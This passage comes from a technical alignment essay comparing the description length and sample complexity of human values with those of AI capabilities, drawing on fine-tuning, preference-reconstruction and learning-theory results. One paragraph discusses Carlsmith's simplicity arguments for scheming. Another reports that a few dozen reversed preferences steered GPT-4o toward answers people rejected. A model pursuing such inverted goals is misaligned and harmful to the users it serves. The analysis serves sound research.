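By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, more optimistic. Barnett accepted that they had never expected AI systems to fail to *understand* human values. But they had also said it was hard to *specify* those values, meaning to obtain a usable function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. GPT-4 will rate outcomes for anyone who asks, and Barnett judged its accuracy to be close to an average person's, without claiming that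 GPT-4 *cares* about those ratings.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, rejecting the reading that it had predicted AI would have trouble understanding human values. Yudkowsky wrote that the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which matters because they are what developers have to get a superintelligence to want. One critic of Barnett pointed out that a program can also phone a random number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program is very short, but it doesn't make a powerful system act on the answer. Others replied that the comparison is unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's understanding could be part of the system that acts.

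Soares and Barnett also disagree about the target score. Soares argued in the discussion that human-level performance on ethical dilemmas is not enough to identify what a powerful system can safely optimise. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require better than human judgement. He reads Yudkowsky's own essay as setting a lower standard, because it refers to the judgements that "you would make".

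None of this shows that values have a short description. GPT-4's weights are a very long specification, and they were learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is help that the complexity of value thesis rules out. Barnett takes the thesis to mean little more than that AI systems must learn values because nobody can write them out by hand, and Yudkowsky draws the same practical conclusion from it. Barnett also quotes another Arbital page, according to which a rule for working out human values from evidence is plausibly much shorter than the values themselves, but every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed as of 2017.

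## Which has the shorter description once a pretrained model is given?

When Millidge calls values simple, he starts from a language model already trained on much of what people have written about right and wrong. The relevant length is therefore conditional on that model, and is the number of bits one has to add to it. Researchers can put an upper limit on this length by experiment, and have done so for a few capabilities.

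Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues set out the measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The *task complexity* of a task $T$ at target score $s$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_s) = \min\{\ell(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge s\}$$

The conditional form lets the program read a model's weights, $\theta$, free of charge:

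$$C(T_s \mid \theta) = \min\{\ell(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge s\}$$

A self-contained program that scores 90% on school maths problems would have to interpret English as well as do arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. If the program could use a good language model, it might be little more than a request to work through the problem. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Nobody can calculate that difference for real tasks, because nobody knows the shortest program that works without a model.

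The measure makes precise the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which the 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. *LIMA* had turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with about 1,000 examples. Critics replied that on many tasks, scores keep rising with far more fine-tuning than that. Both sides can be right once the target score is explicit, because a short program may reach a fairly high $s$ while a slightly higher one takes a much longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that for many tasks $C(T_s)$ is large but $C(T_s \mid \theta)$ is small. "Alignment" here means fitting a model to a task, such as translation, and has no particular connection with human values.

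### Three kinds of program

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of any program that reaches $s$ is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The researchers wrote their programs in Python and treated the language and its libraries as part of the machine, so they counted only the script and any data included with it.

Some of the programs contain training examples compressed with the model. Each word takes as many bits as the loss the model would incur on it in pretraining, so examples the model predicts well take much less space. The program uses the model to decompress the examples, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. The full maths training set of 395,000 worked problems compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 76 bits a problem.

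Other programs include an adapter, usually stored at 16 bits per trained number. An adapter with a million numbers therefore takes 16 million bits. Some adapters have as few as 13 numbers. The remaining programs leave the model's weights unchanged and include a prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. One earlier group trained only a model's output layer, found that this did not bring out mathematical reasoning, and concluded that reasoning is more than superficial. By the new measure, that method gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better program of the same length could do.

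### What maths and instruction-following cost

The experiments used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; translation from English to French; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas.

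None of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% on the maths problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of text, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, its script accounts for 3,704 of those bits and the prompt itself for only about 650. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Evidently the models already had much of the ability these tasks require but did not display it. Donoway and colleagues point out that such a model can have the same initial score as one that lacks the ability.

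The number of bits needed rises steeply with the target score. The best maths score the researchers report for the larger Olmo3 is 78.4%, which took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many as a score of 72.2% took.

| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Bits to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights | Maths | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights | Instructions | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
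| SmolLM3 | Maths | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| SmolLM3 | Instructions | 49.6% | A little over 10⁷ |

Whether following instructions or maths has the shorter description depends on the pretrained model. Following instructions takes five times as many bits as maths with Olmo3, but maths takes thousands of times as many bits as following instructions with SmolLM3.

The huge figure for SmolLM3 is surely far too high, though. Writing out 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, so this program is in effect a complete new copy of the model. Those new weights came from training on the maths set, which compresses to 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the compressed set and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. (Even a method that compresses the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per weight would need 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred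 times as many as the data.) With the program that repeats the training, maths takes perhaps three times as many bits as instructions for SmolLM3. Both figures are upper limits, so a better program could still reverse the order.

The best scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because the same score can be easier to reach on one task than on another. With an untrained network of Olmo3's design, the researchers got at most 1.1% on maths but 26.6% on instructions, presumably because an answer can accidentally follow an instruction such as avoiding commas.

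For the post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits barely improve scores. The scores are also higher than before post-training, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on maths and 70.5% on instructions. But SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data, including synthetic questions drawn from GSM8K's training set and instructions built on IFEval's rules, and the Olmo3 mix also contained training data for both tests. $\theta$ therefore already contained information that the program previously had to supply. Conditional length measures what a model still lacks, so it will fall for anything developers train the model to do, whether that is a capability or a value.

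None of these tasks tests values, since a model can avoid commas and still give terrible advice. But the results are relevant to the dispute, because if a pretrained model needs only 4,358 extra bits to do a good deal of school maths, then needing few extra bits is not special to values. To show that values are simpler than capabilities by this measure, someone would have to plot score against program length for a value task and a range of capabilities, using the same model. No published study appears to have done this.

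### Preferences as a list of principles

The closest line of work compresses people's choices into sentences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a list of at most $n$ principles that best allows a language model to reproduce a set of human choices between two chatbot answers. A model proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges near-duplicates, tests how well each principle predicts the choices, and keeps the ones that help.

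On one set of human judgements, GPT-4o did about as well without any principles as with them. These preferences therefore needed almost no further description for the model to reach its usual score, as Millidge would expect.

The researchers then reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a list of principles drawn from 65 reversed choices, they matched 66%. (On a larger sample the figures were 34% and 61%.) So a short list can also specify roughly the opposite of what people prefer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same lists, so a short description that works for one model may not work for another.

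In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much predicting human choices from a list of principles depends on the list and how much on the model that reads it. They used three sets of human choices and six models, and selected 30 principles at a time. A model with the list in its prompt predicted 64.5% of new choices correctly, compared with 50% by chance. A simple majority vote among the principles got 60.7%. The two methods used the same principles but gave the same answer only 73% of the time.

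Models also disagreed about what the principles meant. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed 72% of the time on which answer it favoured, whereas a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Rewriting the principles closed most of the gap between the vote and the model's own judgement, but the two still differed on more than a fifth of the choices.

If each principle is 60 characters long, which is a guess, the list takes 14,400 bits before compression, the same order of magnitude as the programs for maths. The list leaves out how to resolve conflicts between principles, which the model supplies, so the 14,400 bits aren't a full description of human preferences. A score of 65% is also a low target, and choices between chatbot answers reflect people's taste in layout as well as their values.

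### Why a small addition can go with a long description

Even if someone showed that values add almost nothing to the description of a capable model, it would not follow that values are simple. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity shows why.

Let $V$ be a string that records human values, such as a list of verdicts, and let $C$ be a string that records a capable system. One can describe the pair by describing $C$ and then adding whatever $V$ still needs, or by starting with $V$ and adding whatever $C$ still needs. *Symmetry of information* is the result that both routes have the same total length:

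$$K(V, C) = K(C) + K(V \mid C) = K(V) + K(C \mid V)$$

As Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, state it, this holds up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of the strings' length. For strings of 64 billion bits, that logarithm is 36. Rearranging gives

$$K(V) - K(C) = K(V \mid C) - K(C \mid V)$$

Which of the two is simpler depends on both conditional lengths. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of bits, that describing the capable system takes 1,000 and adding values to it takes another 10, for a total of 1,010. If getting the capable system from a full description of values would take another 110, values by themselves must take 900. Values then add just 1% to the system's description but are still nearly as complex as the system, because the two descriptions share 890.

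With a different figure for the reverse addition, the same 10 leads to a very different result.

| To describe capabilities | To add values to capabilities | To add capabilities to values | To describe values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 110 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 510 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 960 | 50 |

Knowing that values add little to the description of a pretrained model therefore only shows that describing them takes no more than 1,010. Learning more requires the figure in the third column, which nobody has measured. It is probably well below the full description length of a capable system, because a capable system also needs the knowledge of the world used to predict people's verdicts. But a lot would remain to be added, such as how to design a bridge.

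The comparison also depends on what $C$ stands for. If $C$ is the weights of an actual model, its description has to cover everything that training left in them, including old football results and song lyrics. This material increases $K(C)$ without improving the system's planning, so values look simple by comparison. A fair comparison would use the shortest program with the same skills, but nobody has such a program.

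The same problem appears if one adds the model's length back into the maths result. A task's complexity from scratch is at most its conditional complexity plus the length of the model. Stored at 16 bits a weight, the larger Olmo3 takes about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, and the 4,358-bit program adds roughly a hundred-millionth to that. The experiment therefore establishes only the unsurprising bound that reaching 72.2% on school maths from scratch takes at most about half a trillion bits.

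### When the program has to finish

The proof of symmetry relies on exhaustive search and puts no limit on running time. With a limit, the total description length can depend on which object is described first. Take two random prime numbers of 1,000 bits each. Describing them takes nearly 2,000 bits, and adding their product takes almost no more, because a computer can multiply them quickly. Describing the product first also takes nearly 2,000 bits. Given unlimited time, a program of a few lines can then recover the primes by trying every possible factor. But if the program has to finish this century, then as far as anyone knows it must include a good part of one of the primes, which adds at least several hundred bits to the total.

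Goldberg and colleagues report strong evidence that symmetry fails in general for programs that must run in a reasonable time, though proving this would settle some long-standing open problems. Symmetry has already been proved to fail for Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Every program in the experiments with SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had to finish in a practical amount of time, so even good measurements in both directions could not simply be substituted into the equation.

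Real learners depart from the ideal in similar ways. In the theory, a text contains the same information read in either direction, but Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. They also discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The games' rules and the learning procedure are both short, so the trained program contains hardly any information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, even though its network is large. They think this measure misses what the program learned, and propose counting the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from its data.

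AlphaZero supports Rogero's side of the dispute, since it is a real capability with a very short description if running time is ignored. Nobody has a comparable set of rules from which self-play would produce human values. But AlphaZero also shows that such a description may be of little use to someone who needs the trained player soon.

### Pointing to a concept and describing it

Twenty bits are enough to identify any book in a library of a million. A pamphlet and a 500-page history need shelf numbers of the same length, even though the text of the history might take 8 million bits, so a short shelf number doesn't mean that the book is short.

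A prompt can point a model to something it has already learned, and *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) offers a way to measure how much the prompt retrieves. Pass uses the language model itself as the machine that defines description length. In the simplest version, the length of a text is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would produce it, and the value of a prompt is the number of bits by which it shortens the text. A fuller version also counts the time the model spends thinking. A short hint can be worth more than a long prompt, which may save no bits at all.

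Pass tested the measure on school maths, but it could also apply to values. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 human verdicts a probability of 50%, so that the list takes 1,000 bits. If the prompt "Answer as a decent person would." raises each probability to 95%, the list takes only 74 bits, a saving of 926. The prompt has 32 characters, or 256 bits, so the other 670 bits of the saving came from the model. Anyone who has the model can recover all 1,000 verdicts from the prompt and the remaining 74 bits, but this doesn't show how long a description would be without the model.

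Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, applies the distinction to an AI system's goals. A network might need 23 parameters to represent pleasure and 10,000 to represent *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese term for beauty that is imperfect and impermanent. But once it has both concepts, a goal can amount to "go for that", and it is not clear why "that" should take more space for one concept than for the other. Even if the network kept its concepts in a numbered list with simpler ones nearer the front, and pleasure was number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, their addresses would take only 4 and 17 bits. For a network with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, the average address need not be longer than 50 bits.

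Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture. Networks may not contain a tidy list of concepts or a slot for a goal, and turning a concept into something that guides behaviour may take a longer description for some concepts than for others. He expects the differences to be very small but calls this uncertain territory. If they are that small, a short pointer does not set human values apart, because almost anything else the model understands would have one too. The reversed preferences are a small example.

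A pointer also requires the model to have a suitable concept of "good", and the evidence on whether models have one is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models come out of pretraining with moral concepts separated internally, much as people separate them. This supports the idea that later training can find values rather than build them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked at six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, and found related but distinct directions for them. When a dilemma set two concerns against each other, the models represented the tension itself, "not a pre-resolved judgment". Pointers to fairness and loyalty would then not specify what to do about a friend who cheats. A pointer could instead target the verdict the model would give if asked, but it would inherit any mistakes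 in the model's judgement.

Some alignment researchers think a pointer to human values is harder to specify than the values themselves. *The Pointers Problem* places the conceptual difficulty there because people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, which they may never observe directly. For example, a widower may want his late wife's wishes respected, but no sensor can detect those wishes. A follow-up essay of the same name describes a "compressed pointer", which could give an AI system the goal of cooperating with human goals before it knew much about them. This is close to Yudkowsky's "meta" solution. The system's goal might be far simpler than human goals, but only because it refers to them, and the system would still have to learn from people what those goals are.

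Task complexity cannot measure whether a system has such a goal. A program's score depends only on its outputs for the test inputs, so a 256-bit prompt that makes a model predict human verdicts gets full credit even if the model would never act on them.

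## Which can be learned from fewer examples?

A target with a short description leaves few candidate rules to choose from, so an ideal learner can find it from few examples. Let $H$ be a finite list of candidate rules. Suppose that one of them is exactly right, and that every example gives the right answer for a random case. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits one example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any candidate this bad fits all $m$ examples is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

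$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The learner can then pick any candidate that fits all the examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that candidate will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases.

Yudkowsky's illustration of fragility used a 1,000-byte description of values. That is 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ candidates. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the bound is 100 × (5,545 + 3), or about 555,000 examples. Now suppose that a pretrained model has already ruled out all but $2^{20}$ candidates, roughly a million, and that the right one is still among them. The bound falls by 99.7%, to 100 × (13.9 + 3.0), or about 1,700 examples, even though the values and the required accuracy are the same.

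At 1% error, each bit of description adds about 69 examples to the bound, whether the target is a value or a capability. If the model has a million candidates left, the bound is about 1,700 examples for a value or an engineering skill. For a model that starts from nothing, the bound increases with the target's description length. For a pretrained model, it depends on how much the model still has to learn about the target, and nobody has compared that amount for values and capabilities.

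The bound gives a number of examples that is enough, but fewer may do. For the parity rule with 10 secret switches, it gives about 3,500 at 1% error and 99% confidence, although 51 are enough. But because a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, identifying an arbitrary 8,000-bit description exactly takes at least about 8,000 verdicts.

People also disagree about values and make mistakes, so there may be no candidate that fits every example. The learner then has to estimate how often each candidate is wrong. Estimating every error rate to within one percentage point takes $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta})$ examples, which is about 28 million from nothing and 88,000 with the pretrained model. Learning to run a company also takes extra examples for this reason, since a good decision can still lose money, but school maths mostly doesn't because its answers are either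 right or wrong.

An average error of 1% may also be too lenient for values. The guarantee doesn't specify which 1% of cases the learner gets wrong, and 99% accuracy is poor if the errors fall on the rare decisions that could kill people. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, but a system that acts in the world will create situations that were uncommon among its examples.

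### Learning what someone wants by watching

Another bound concerns a learner that watches an expert act. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features of the situation. For a driver, one feature might be a collision and another might be driving in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not their weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it will come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's total reward if the number of demonstrations is at least

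$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses 1% of its value for each step the agent waits for it.

One participant in the debate has used this formula to argue that AI systems can learn human values from behaviour only if those values have few dimensions. By their calculation, values with 1,000 dimensions require about 20 billion demonstrations, and values with 10 dimensions require roughly 200 times fewer. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$ roughly reproduces these figures, giving 21 billion demonstrations for $k = 1{,}000$ and 120 million for $k = 10$, a ratio of 177.

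But 21 billion is again a sufficient number, and the calculation treats it as necessary. The tolerance is also very strict. The reward is at most 1 per step, so with this discount the total cannot exceed 100, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a shortfall of a thousandth of that maximum. Allowing a tenth of the maximum instead reduces the two figures to 2.1 million and 12,000.

The experiments needed far less data than the formula suggests. Abbeel and Ng placed an agent on a grid with 64 features. The formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this case at the same settings, but a few were enough to come close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator, the agent learned a driving style from a single two-minute demonstration.

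The 200-fold saving does not hold up either. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a tighter bound for a similar method:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is at most a third of $\varepsilon$. The number of dimensions now appears only inside the logarithm. With the same settings, 1,000 dimensions take about 190 million demonstrations and 10 dimensions take 108 million, so a hundred times as many dimensions require less than twice as much data. Syed and Schapire believed that the tighter analysis also applies to the earlier method. Values may well have few dimensions, but these formulas give little reason to think that the number of demonstrations depends on it.

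Both bounds leave out the task of recognising the features, which is probably the hardest part. For human values, the features would have to include whether somebody feels humiliated and whether a promise was sincere. The bounds also assume that the learner can already work out the best behaviour for any reward, so they count the examples needed to learn values once the capability to act on them is in place. The guarantee covers only matching the expert's performance, and Abbeel and Ng note that the learner may never recover the expert's real reward.

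Good values had no advantage in the driving simulator. One of the five styles was to avoid collisions and keep right where possible, and another was to hit as many cars as possible. The learner imitated both after two minutes.

### A thousand examples on each side

*LIMA* (2023) is the classic case of a language model appearing to learn values from very little data. It trained an assistant on about 1,000 examples, but these mostly taught a manner of answering, so they show less about values than the word "alignment" in the paper's full title suggests. The assistant was also less robust than commercial ones, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response.

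Two years later, researchers got similar results for reasoning. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on 817 maths problems with worked solutions. It scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American school competition, whereas earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5%. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. It scored 57% on the 2024 AIME when they made it produce longer reasoning. *LIMR* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on 1,389 well-chosen problems worked at least as well as on the full set of 8,523.

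*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a small maths model on a single problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

Another problem that worked well as the only example asks for the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The model could nearly solve it before training. In 58% of 128 attempts it answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8. Wang and colleagues found that with some problems the gain may come mainly from correcting the format of the model's answers, and that format also accounts for a large part of the gain from the full set. They also raised the MATH500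 score by 27.4 points by encouraging more varied output, with no reward for right answers and no information about mathematics. That is nearly three quarters of the 37.6 points gained in the one-problem run that reached 73.6%.

"One example" also means something different here than in the bound for a list of candidates. The model attempted its one problem 1,024 times in every training step, and each attempt received a new mark. With the sail problem, it did not overfit until after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so a step can supply up to 1,024 bits. A worked solution contains many more bits, but the model has no way to separate the useful ones from the rest, so it has to learn the writer's phrasing along with the method.

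The totals also leave out the work of choosing the examples. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models to discard those that were too easy. Picking 817 problems from ten million can by itself convey up to about 12,000 bits of information.

Learning from few examples is therefore not unique to values. It isn't unique to good values either, since 65 reversed choices were enough to write principles that pushed GPT-4o towards the answers people had rejected. Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed to bring out a skill is not limited by the complexity of the task, but depends on how completely pretraining has covered the necessary knowledge and how well the examples show the model how to use it. If they are right, we can learn a lot about the pretrained model from the number of fine-tuning examples it needs, but very little about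 whether values are simpler than reasoning.

### How many bits a model takes from its examples

Two models can start with the same score, train on the same examples and finish with the same score, although one already had the skill and the other had to acquire it. Excess description length separates the two cases by looking at how the losses fall along the way. Let $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ be the loss in bits on example $i$ when the model first meets it, before training on it. Let $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. For $n$ training examples, Donoway and colleagues define

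$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who starts with the same model and, as the answers arrive, trains it in the same way. The second term is the number of bits still needed to send $n$ new answers using the finished model. The difference is the amount of information the model learned from its training data and can use on new cases.

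Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches 0.1 bits after ten questions. Its losses during training add up to 10 + 99 = 109 bits, and its losses on 1,000 new questions would total 100 bits, so its excess description length is 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, with an average loss of 0.55 bits. Its excess description length is 550 − 100 = 450 bits, fifty times as much. The first pattern suggests elicitation, in which training brings out an ability the model already has, while the second suggests teaching.

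Donoway and colleagues use toy cases to explain how so few bits can be enough. In one, a model can already answer a question in 1,024 ways and assigns equal probability to each being the one the user wants. If each way gives a different answer, seeing the right answer once identifies the rule. Encoding that answer takes 10 bits and later answers take none, so the excess description length is 10 bits. This is true however complicated the rules are, because the example only has to select one. A yes-or-no answer can occasionally identify the rule too, if only one rule gives "yes" and the answer is "yes", but on average it can't supply more than one bit.

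In another toy case, a rule applies only to rare inputs. If it saves $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by $\pi\Delta$ bits per input. For example, if a rule about whom to treat first after a disaster saves 1 bit but applies to one decision in 10,000, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits. A model that never learns the rule will have almost the same average loss as one that does, and anyone judging by the average will conclude that both have learned the values equally well. It takes about 30,000 random examples to have a 95% chance of including even one such case. Developers can add these cases on purpose, but only if they think of them.

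Rare cases matter for capabilities too, such as flying a plane. How much more they matter for values depends on the job. A coding assistant that fails on one unusual request in 10,000 is still very useful, whereas a system with a great deal of power might face its most important moral decision only once.

The measure's result depends on the training procedure, so a comparison between values and capabilities would have to use the same procedure for both. A model also quickly learns formatting, such as writing "The answer is", and the early drop in loss then looks like a gain in ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

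*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies the measure to several families of real models, on tasks covering arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out much of the best performance a model could reach. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference came from whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

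Most of those tasks test capabilities, so capabilities can take as little training to bring out as anyone claims values do. To compare the two, one could compute the excess description length for a set of moral judgements and for a set of reasoning tasks, using the same model and training procedure. A low figure for values would show that the model already had them, but not how much training it had needed to learn them.

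### Does plentiful text mean that values need little data?

Millidge's point that people write about values so much explains why a model might learn them early, but sample complexity is the amount of data needed to learn something, not the amount supplied. A model could learn values before capabilities because its training data contains more examples of them, even if values take more examples to learn.

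Suppose, with invented figures, that a model needs 10 billion words to learn what people value and 1 billion to learn how to run a chemical plant. If its pretraining text has 100 billion words about people's choices and quarrels but only 100 million about chemical plants, the model will learn what people value but not how to run the plant, even though learning the values takes ten times as much data.

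The history of the small-data results can support either side. According to Ye and colleagues, pretraining on a general collection of text was enough for the helpful manner of *LIMA*, whereas their own result required later models with much more mathematics in their pretraining and more room to reason. They report that Llama 2, a model from 2023, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, while its successor used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. An optimist can fairly say that ordinary writing prepared models for good conversation, while reasoning required a special effort. But good conversation is only a small part of good values. Ordinary writing also contains far more conversation than proof, so the difference may again come from the amount of relevant text.

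The number of words children hear gives a hint about how much data is needed to learn values. A child hears about 110 million words by the age of twenty, around one 16,000th of what Llama 2 was trained on. If that is enough to acquire an adult's values, a learner that starts where a child does needs far fewer words than a model gets. However, a child starts with innate drives and also learns from experiences that a word count leaves out, such as being hugged, scolded and excluded from games.

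The direct way to separate how much text about values a model needs from how much it usually gets would be to pretrain a series of models on less and less of that text, find the smallest amount at which they still reach the target score $s$, and do the same for a capability. None of the fine-tuning experiments does this, since they all start with a model already pretrained on the full corpus. Deciding what to remove would be difficult, because a court report or a novel about jealousy can teach a lot about right and wrong without using either word. Removing all such text would also leave an unusual training set.

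Millidge's point is still useful to a developer who already has the text, because how much data values need makes no practical difference if the internet supplies it for free. But this advantage may not last, because programs can set and mark new sums or coding exercises indefinitely, giving some capabilities more examples without human work, while collecting new human judgements takes time and money. More text also can't help a learner choose between two goals that fit all of it equally well.

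### When many people have to agree on many objectives

Both Millidge's argument and the bound for a list of candidates treat values as one target. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) instead considers $N$ agents, some human and some AI, that have to agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, the expected scores of every two agents differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every objective.

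Nayebi proves that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits of communication. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives.

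With one person, one AI system and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 270 bits for 10 objectives and 27,000 bits for 1,000, up to a constant factor that the proof doesn't specify. 27,000 bits is about 3,400 characters, or a page or two of text, so this bound doesn't make 1,000 objectives intractable. The number of bits becomes impossibly large only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every describable situation needs its own objective.

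Nayebi's other bounds are larger but need more assumptions. One covers agents who first reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular method, and whose beliefs each bit of a message can shift by only a limited factor. They need on the order of

$$M N^2\left(D\nu + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

bits, where $D$ is the number of possible states and $\nu$ measures how far apart their beliefs are at the start. Thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish about a billion states. With $\nu = 0.1$, the 27,000 bits for 1,000 objectives become about 430 billion.

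Another bound applies to agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If they differ only over an extremely rare event, the number of samples they need may grow as $e^D$, where $D$ is the number of states. With 50 states, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. This is a much harsher version of the disaster rule that applies to one decision in 10,000. Nayebi sensibly concludes that developers should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly.

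All of these are worst cases. The proofs show that difficult objectives and beliefs exist, but not whether human values are among them. Nayebi replies that real agents, with their limited reasoning and noisy communication, can only do worse than ideal ones. That is true when both face the same problem, but human values may be much easier to learn than the worst case. They overlap a great deal, so learning what a person thinks about lying to a friend also helps predict what they think about lying to a colleague. A pretrained model that can already predict most of what people will say also starts far closer to agreement than in the worst case.

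The bounds also apply to any function that scores states. The same formula would hold if the 1,000 objectives were 1,000 criteria for judging bridge designs, so the model can't show that values need more communication than capabilities do. And agreement about scores doesn't guarantee that an AI system will act on them.

The factor $N^2$ may still point to a real difference. Engineers who disagree about a bridge can load it with lorries and see whether it stands, which leaves them much less need to persuade each other. No similar test settles whether a city should spend its money on a hospice or a school, so a system meant to respect the whole city's values has to hear from many people. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* makes the related argument that no system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can represent diverse values closely and withstand attacks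 and unfamiliar conditions while also keeping the number of samples and the computation manageable. The number of examples needed to learn values therefore depends partly on whose values they are. A system can learn one person's values from that person, but it may need thousands of people to answer the same question to learn a city's.

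## Which takes less computation?

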